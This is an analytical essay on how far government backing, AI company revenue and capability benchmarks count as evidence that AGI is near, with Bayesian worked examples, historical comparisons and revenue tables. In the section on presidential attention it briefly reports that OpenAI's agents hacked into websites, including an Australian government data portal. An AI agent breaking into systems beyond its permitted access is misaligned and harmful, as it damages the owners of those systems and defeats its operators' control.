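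A 30-day head start barely helps someone forecast four years ahead, because the public soon sees the same model. Officials might also learn about systems that a laboratory doesn't plan to release for a year, which would help more. Even then, a test of computer hacking doesn't measure whether a system can do most economically valuable work, so officials could have excellent evidence that a model is dangerous without having better evidence than anyone else about AGI.

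Or officials may believe what AI companies tell them. The companies have plenty of access to officials, and they and their executives pay for influence. Leading the Future and Public First together spent well over $100 million on the midterms, and both get much of their money from the technology industry. If officials' support only reflects the companies' forecasts, it gives no further evidence to a forecaster who has already considered those forecasts. Statisticians call this screening off.

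Industrial policy is a third explanation. A government may want chip factories, exports and jobs, and it would want them just as much if it thought AGI was 50 years away.

Governments also hedge against their rivals. Sarma and colleagues point out that defense planners prepare for a war over Taiwan or an attack like the September 11 attacks, even if they think these are unlikely, because the consequences would be so serious. A government that fears a rival, like a company that fears a competitor, may therefore spend heavily on AI without thinking AGI is likely. The responses to the Fifth Generation were partly hedges of this kind.

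The table gives illustrative chances of seeing backing like today's if governments acted for only one of these reasons.

| Reason for backing AI | Chance of today's backing if AGI is near | Chance if it is not | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials have seen private evidence that AGI is near | 60% | 5% | 12 |
| Officials believe companies' forecasts | 80% | 65% | 1.2 |
| Industrial policy | 70% | 70% | 1.0 |
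| Hedging against a rival | 90% | 80% | 1.1 |

(The 5% in the top row allows for officials misreading what they have seen.)

Nobody outside government knows which reason dominates. Suppose a forecaster gives private evidence a weight of 10% and each of the other three reasons 30%. The chance of today's backing is then 78% if AGI is near and 65% if it is not. That likelihood ratio of 1.2 raises a 20% prior that AGI is near to 23%. Raising it to about 31% would require a weight of 50% on private evidence, which seems far too high given that the published programs are mainly about chips, factories and adoption, and the US still licenses some chip sales to China.

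### Apollo and the campaign against cancer

Governments could also make AGI more likely by funding it, regardless of what officials know about how near it is. Two American programs outside AI show how much the effect of such funding depends on the state of the science.

In May 1961 President Kennedy asked Congress to commit to landing a person on the moon within the decade. The Soviet Union had put the first human in space six weeks earlier, and the US had managed only a 15-minute flight. NASA's budget rose to more than 4% of federal spending in the mid-1960s, and astronauts landed in July 1969. The same share of today's federal budget would be about $300 billion a year, far more than any of the public AI programs above.

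In December 1971, President Nixon signed the National Cancer Act, which authorized about $1.6 billion over three years. Campaigners had compared the task to the moon landing, and some hoped for a cure by 1976, the country's 200th birthday. Sidney Farber, a pioneer of chemotherapy, said that a cure was close and that only will, money and planning were lacking. The age-adjusted US cancer death rate kept rising until 1991. It has since fallen by about a third, partly because fewer people smoke and because screening and treatment have improved.

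Both presidents had political motives. Kennedy wanted to beat the Soviet Union, and Nixon wanted to keep a likely opponent, Senator Edward Kennedy, from taking credit for action on cancer. A forecaster could not have predicted from their determination which program would meet its deadline.

The difference was what scientists already understood. Engineers in 1961 could calculate the thrust needed to send a given weight to the moon, and they could test each engine and docking maneuver separately. Much of the work was still very hard, but they knew what they had to build. Cancer researchers in 1971 did not know what made a normal cell malignant, so they could not know which treatment to develop, however large their budget. The money paid for much of the biology behind later drugs, but nobody could have planned the schedule.

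AGI research falls somewhere between the moon program and the war on cancer. Scaling laws give AGI developers more to plan with than cancer researchers had in 1971. But developers can't calculate how much computing AGI would take, or show that computing is the only thing missing, so they are in a weaker position than the moon program's engineers were. Two programs are too few to estimate a success rate, but they do show that a program with strong political backing can meet its deadline or miss it by decades.

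### Is today's attention different in kind?

Officials in the 1980s were responding to a Japanese plan and a few specialized programs, whereas today's officials can test working systems themselves. No American president met a foreign leader to discuss keeping expert systems under human control. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that in September Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Eight weeks later he announced that he would negotiate some with China, and said of superintelligence that "it may be too super". Because he acted against his stated preferences, this is better evidence than if he had repeated them, and someone who already suspected that officials had private evidence could reasonably count it in favor of AGI being near.

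However, several things had happened by then that would worry a president who had never heard of AGI. OpenAI had acknowledged that its agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. Technology outages in the US had grown serious enough for Trump to replace the White House's cyber director, and his party had just lost Congress in an election in which AI was unpopular. He also gave up very little, since the guardrails have no published terms. The promise about military decisions also has a precedent. In November 2024, when AI systems were much less capable, President Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons.

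Unlike in the 1980s, governments are now paying attention to AI partly because of incidents involving existing AI systems. Those incidents are good evidence that AI has become powerful and hard to control. But they are public knowledge, so a forecaster who has already taken them into account learns little more from knowing that presidents are worried.

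## What revenue and use add to tests of capability

Customers also judge existing AI systems when they decide whether to keep paying for them. But until October 2026, outsiders had little reliable information about how much customers were spending. Shortly before Anthropic filed to sell shares, Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* pointed out that there were still no audited figures for the company's profits, cash flow or dependence on large customers.

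### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn

Anthropic published a share prospectus on October 26, added third-quarter results on November 2 and began trading on November 19. It raised $81.3 billion, a record for a first share sale, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). OpenAI has filed its prospectus confidentially and plans to list in 2027, so its figures still come from executives and leaks.

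| Figure | Amount | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's revenue, 2024 | $0.39 billion | Annual accounts in the prospectus, audited |
| Anthropic's revenue, 2025 | $4.59 billion | Annual accounts in the prospectus, audited |
| Anthropic's revenue, July–September 2026 | $16.96 billion | Company-stated in the prospectus, normally unaudited |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue, 2025 | Over $20 billion | Company-stated, by its finance chief |
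| OpenAI's annualized revenue, end of September 2026 | Close to $50 billion | Company-stated, by its finance chief in an interview |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue, end of November 2026 | $50 billion | Unnamed sources |

US rules require an auditor to check the annual accounts in a prospectus, but not the quarterly ones. The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard warning that no regulator has confirmed its accuracy. But investors can sue over false figures, so even the unaudited figures are more trustworthy than leaked ones.

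Leaked figures for both OpenAI and Anthropic have been badly wrong. Press reports in September put OpenAI's annualized revenue at about $70 billion, but documents the Financial Times obtained in October put it close to $50 billion. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* quotes one explanation, that the higher figure counted gross revenue from OpenAI's partnerships to make the company easier to compare with Anthropic. Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* says investors took a baseline of $40 billion and added the 70% growth OpenAI had told them about, which gives $68 billion. Leaks about Anthropic understated its costs. Its prospectus shows an operating loss of $8.06 billion for 2025, so it spent about $12.7 billion that year, not the $9.7 billion in earlier press reports.

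A run rate is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. In its prospectus, Anthropic multiplies the last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and monthly subscription fees by 12, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic Files S-1 for ANT IPO with $16.3B H1 2026 Revenue*. OpenAI combines subscriptions with a projection of recent usage, according to *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. OpenAI declined to explain the calculation to Fortune.

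Run rates can overstate a growing company's annual revenue, but Anthropic's reported run rate of $65 billion at the end of July was reasonably close to its annualized revenue for the whole third quarter, $68 billion. Adding OpenAI's $50 billion gives about $118 billion for the two companies, though they count revenue differently.

### Whether revenue can catch up with spending

A data center earns money for several years, so comparing $118 billion with this year's capital spending would be misleading. A better benchmark comes from Wachter and Wachter's model, in which the AI sector's capital must eventually earn about $440 billion a year more than it did before the boom.

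Only part of the laboratories' revenue reaches the owners of data centers. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports that Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs rose by $14.4 billion, or 329%, in the first nine months of 2026, which implies a total of about $18.8 billion, or 57% of revenue. If the two laboratories were the only source of the extra $440 billion and passed on 57% of their revenue, they would need revenue of about $770 billion a year, 6.5 times what they earn now. To reach that by the end of 2030, their revenue would have to grow by about 55% a year.

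This estimate is too strict in one respect, because Google, Meta and Microsoft also use AI to sell advertising and software. But some of the laboratories' payments cover electricity and staff, and the companies are still adding data centers, so in those respects it is too lenient.

Optimists can point out that Anthropic is growing much faster than 55% a year, with revenue up 47% in the third quarter alone. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company spent $7.3 billion on computing in 2025 and had $4.6 billion in revenue. Computing has since fallen from about 160% of revenue to 57%. Leaving out stock-based pay and charitable donations, Anthropic had a 15% operating margin in the third quarter. Its customers also seem to be doing more than experimenting, since companies that paid it $100 a year ago now pay about $900 on average.

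Skeptics think the growth is fading. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the slowdown followed a quarter in which revenue grew 144%, and that the company went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million. Price cuts and discounts reduced its third-quarter revenue by about $600 million. Its five largest customers provide about a quarter of its revenue, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. Before the listing, the research firm New Constructs estimated that the company was worth $150 billion, while the initial share price valued it at about $1.5 trillion, counting all the shares it may have to issue.

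OpenAI looks weaker. Its annualized revenue did not grow in October or November and was nearly 20% below its internal target. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*, reports that the company expects to burn $45 billion in cash this year. It has also promised to buy about $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade. Spread evenly over four years, the yearly bill would be nearly four times its present annualized revenue.

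Two flat months at one company are too little evidence that demand has peaked, especially when some of its customers may have gone to a competitor. The gap could close if growth slowed gently, but a long pause would make that difficult because the chips wear out in four to six years. Either outcome would be weak evidence about AGI, since revenue of $770 billion a year is only about 1.5% of what the world's workers earn.

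### Building data centers and using models

People who say that AI is already driving the economy often don't distinguish the money companies spend on data centers from what people produce with the models.

Gross domestic product (GDP) counts investment as well as consumption, so building a data center raises it immediately, even if the center never serves a customer. GDP also subtracts imports, so if a company spends $10 billion on a site, including $6 billion on chips and servers made abroad, American GDP rises by only about $4 billion.

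The earlier estimate that AI investment accounted for about a fifth of US growth by the end of 2025 refers to this building work. Such estimates are rough because official statistics have no category for AI. The San Francisco Fed's *Is Optimism for Artificial Intelligence Boosting Investment?* (2026) finds that computing equipment, software and data center construction made up a third of American business investment in the third quarter of 2025, the highest share since 1947. That share includes a lot of ordinary software, and data center buildings made up only 1% of business investment.

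To isolate AI's part, the study searched companies' quarterly calls with investors for sentences about AI and counted the positive and negative words in them. Companies that spoke about AI much more positively than average accounted for all the growth in listed firms' capital spending from early 2024 to late 2025. Most of that growth came from Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, while many other companies that praised AI barely raised their investment.

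What companies produce by using AI is harder to measure. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, surveyed 748 senior finance executives between November 2025 and January 2026 and asked how AI had changed their companies' revenue, employment and productivity. More than half of the companies had invested in AI. Of those that had not, 42% thought the technology was too immature.

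Executives believed, on average, that AI had raised output per worker by 1.8% in 2025. Baslandze and colleagues also calculated the gain using the changes in revenue and headcount that the same executives attributed to AI. For instance, if AI raises a company's revenue by 0.6% and lets it employ 0.2% fewer people, revenue per worker rises by about 0.8%. Calculated this way, the gain was about 0.8% in finance and other highly skilled services, and about 0.4% in manufacturing, construction and less skilled services.

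The executives expected the calculated gains to roughly double in 2026 and to exceed 2% in highly skilled services. They expected AI to reduce total employment by less than 0.4%. The typical company, with 118 employees, planned to spend $35,000 on AI that year, or about $300 per employee.

These are executives' own estimates, and few companies can separate AI's effect from everything else that changed in a year. The answers also predate the models released in 2026. Baslandze and colleagues think the gains executives believe they got may exceed the calculated gains because extra revenue arrives late. The gains from computers also came late, since computers were in most offices by the late 1980s but did not clearly raise American productivity until the 1990s. Executives may also overrate AI. In a randomized trial by METR in early 2025, 16 experienced software developers took 19% longer when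 they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster.

Other experiments have found large gains in single tasks. Access to an AI assistant helped customer support agents resolve about 15% more problems an hour. In trials at three companies, software developers with an AI coding tool completed about 26% more tasks. A company's output rises by much less if the rest of its work doesn't speed up.

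The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in 2026 that AI tools had raised coding activity by up to 180%, while software releases rose by only 30% and downloads showed no matching increase. People still have to decide what to build, review and test the code, and persuade others to use it. As a rough estimate, if releases grow in proportion to coding activity raised to some power *a*, then 1.3 = 2.8^*a* and *a* ≈ 0.25. Ten times as much coding would then raise releases by only about 80%, with everything else unchanged.

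Anthropic's growth fits this pattern. Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, yet the company's workforce had grown by about 170% in a year. A company whose AI could do most of its work would have had less reason to hire so many people. But its revenue had grown about 13-fold, so it was earning far more per employee than before.

### From useful models to AGI

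Revenue shows that customers find current models useful. XCON was also useful to DEC, but it did not lead to anything close to AGI. A forecaster who infers near-term AGI from revenue must also assume that the methods behind today's paid work will extend to most other work by the end of 2030.

Much of today's revenue comes from coding, where a program can often check whether an answer works and AI developers have vast numbers of examples to train models on. Managing a building site or negotiating a contract offers neither advantage. Revenue would be stronger evidence that AGI is near if it were spread evenly across occupations. More than half of the Fortune 500 companies each pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year, but a large bank might spend all of that in its software department.

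Another premise is that AI will become good enough at research to overcome these obstacles itself. In thezvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic's core business plan is to "close the loop" by using AI to improve AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it can't. If that reading is right, even a company with 13-fold growth isn't relying on selling more of its current products. But the prospectus only describes a plan, and customers who pay for coding help today are not counting on it to work.

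The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has used revenue growth as a reference point for forecasting AGI. The reasoning is that AI able to do most work should eventually earn about as much as people earn for that work, so extending the revenue trend gives a rough date. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue rose from about $28 billion at the end of 2025 to about $118 billion by the third quarter of 2026, a 4.2-fold increase in nine months, or nearly sevenfold a year.

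| Yearly growth from late 2026 | Revenue at the end of 2030 | Revenue reaches $50 trillion, the world's total wages |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | $2.2 trillion | 2035 |
| Threefold | $13 trillion | 2032 |
| Nearly sevenfold | $400 trillion | Late 2029 |

Only the last row gives AGI by 2030, and it also implies that two companies would earn several times the world's economic output a year later. Growth has to slow at some point, and the AGI date depends almost entirely on when. OpenAI's lack of growth in the autumn may be the start of that slowdown.

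The $50 trillion target is doubtful too. Competing laboratories might charge a tenth of a human wage for the same work, so AI could do all of it for $5 trillion. If revenue tripled every year, it would reach $5 trillion in early 2030, two years before it reached $50 trillion. AGI could also exist for a year or more before companies reorganized enough to buy much of it. Or AI could earn trillions from advertising, entertainment and a few professions without being able to do most jobs.

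Revenue also partly depends on the spending it is supposed to justify. OpenAI's annualized revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to $20 billion in 2025 while its computing capacity grew from 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts, according to Storyboard18's *OpenAI revenue tops $20 billion as computing capacity triples*. That is about $10 billion per gigawatt in both years. If a shortage of computing was limiting sales, revenue grew as fast as OpenAI could obtain data centers, and a forecast that extends this growth mostly assumes that investment will keep growing too.

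Revenue is more useful for checking the fastest forecasts than for predicting dates. If AI were going to take over most work within two or three years, customers should already be spending much more each quarter. Another year of revenue figures like OpenAI's for October and November would be hard to reconcile with those forecasts.

### What capability tests measure

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of how much work AI can do alone. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and runs each AI model on the same tasks. It then fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as tasks take people longer. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve shows a 50% success rate.

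By this measure, GPT-4, released in March 2023, could handle tasks of about four minutes. GPT-5, released in August 2025, could handle tasks of about three and a half hours. In May 2026, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. METR also warned that it can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours, because too few of its tasks take that long.

A model with a 16-hour horizon can't necessarily replace someone for two working days. It fails about half the time on tasks of that length, which is unacceptable in most jobs. When METR introduced the measure in 2025, the horizon for 80% success was about a fifth as long as the horizon for 50%. METR's tasks also come with clear instructions and a way to score the result, while an employee often has to work out what the boss wants and deal with colleagues who disagree.

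Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines scores from many tests. Because developers run different tests on different models and old tests become too easy, Epoch AI estimates the difficulty of each test and the ability of each model that best fit the scores, rather than taking a simple average. GPT-5 is at 150 on this scale, and GPT-6 Astra reached 167 in September 2026. The index has risen by about 14 points a year since 2024.

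No score on the index corresponds to AGI. The index's units are arbitrary, so 17 points could be most of the remaining distance to AGI or a small part of it. The index also measures only abilities that somebody has written a test for, and developers may train their models on material that resembles the tests.

Both measures still give a forecaster information that money does not. They record what a model did, regardless of how well its developer sold it or how optimistic investors were, and they go back far enough to show a trend.

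### Counting the same progress twice

Customers, investors and test designers are all reacting to the same models. Once the test results are known, much of the money may therefore add no further evidence that AGI is near, just as support from officials who simply believe companies' forecasts adds no evidence beyond the forecasts themselves.

In the first section's example, a likelihood ratio of 3 raised a 20% prior to 43%, which is odds of 3 to 4. Suppose today's test results have that ratio and the money, taken by itself, has a ratio of 2. Multiplying the odds by 2 gives 6 to 4, or 60%. This calculation is correct only if money and test results are independent, given whether AGI is near.

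The table shows how money could have a ratio of 2 on its own but a much lower one once the forecaster knows the test results. All the percentages are invented.

| | AGI near | AGI not near | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of strong test results | 60% | 20% | 3 |
| Chance of a boom after strong results | 88% | 80% | 1.1 |
| Chance of a boom after weak results | 17% | 17% | 1 |
| Chance of a boom overall | 60% | 30% | 2 |

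(The overall chance when AGI is near is 0.6 × 88% + 0.4 × 17%, and when it is not near, 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 17%.)

A forecaster who hadn't seen the test results would learn a fair amount from the boom, because booms mostly follow strong results, and strong results are more common when AGI is near. But a forecaster who has seen the results should multiply the odds by 1.1 instead of 2. The odds become 0.25 × 3 × 1.1 = 0.825, a probability of 45%. Treating the money as independent evidence would give 60%, which is 15 percentage points more than the evidence justifies.

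The order of the evidence makes no difference. A person who noticed the boom first would go from 20% to 33%, and then to 45% after learning the test results.

The last ratio, for the money, is further from 1 the more spenders know that the tests don't show. Customers know how the models perform in their own businesses, and laboratories know about models they have not released. For anyone who follows the tests closely, 1.1 seems fair. A person who distrusts benchmarks should use a ratio below 3 for the tests and above 1.1 for the money.

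### What revenue shows that tests miss

Revenue is better evidence than a test of whether a model is reliable enough to be worth using, because customers have to bear the cost of its mistakes and assign staff to check its work. A model that solves 70% of the problems in a test may be worth a lot to a company, but it may be worth nothing if the company can't quickly spot the other 30%.

Training a model to do well on a public test is easier than persuading thousands of companies to keep renewing contracts. More than 11,900 customers each paid Anthropic at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, up from about 950 a year earlier. That makes it much harder to argue that the models are good only at benchmarks.

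Revenue can also reflect users' dislike of a model. OpenAI's sales stalled after it released GPT-6.2, which several early testers disliked, though customers may also have left because a competitor was cheaper. One tester preferred Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for coding but was very impressed by how GPT-6.2 operates a computer. A single capability score would not show this difference.

Revenue does not capture some things that matter more for AGI. Price cuts can reduce it even as people use the models more. It also doesn't reflect the capability of a system that a laboratory keeps to itself. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not meet its safety standards, so it brought in no money from customers, however capable it was. If AI research becomes mostly automatic, the first signs will probably appear inside the laboratories, in work that nobody outside has paid for.
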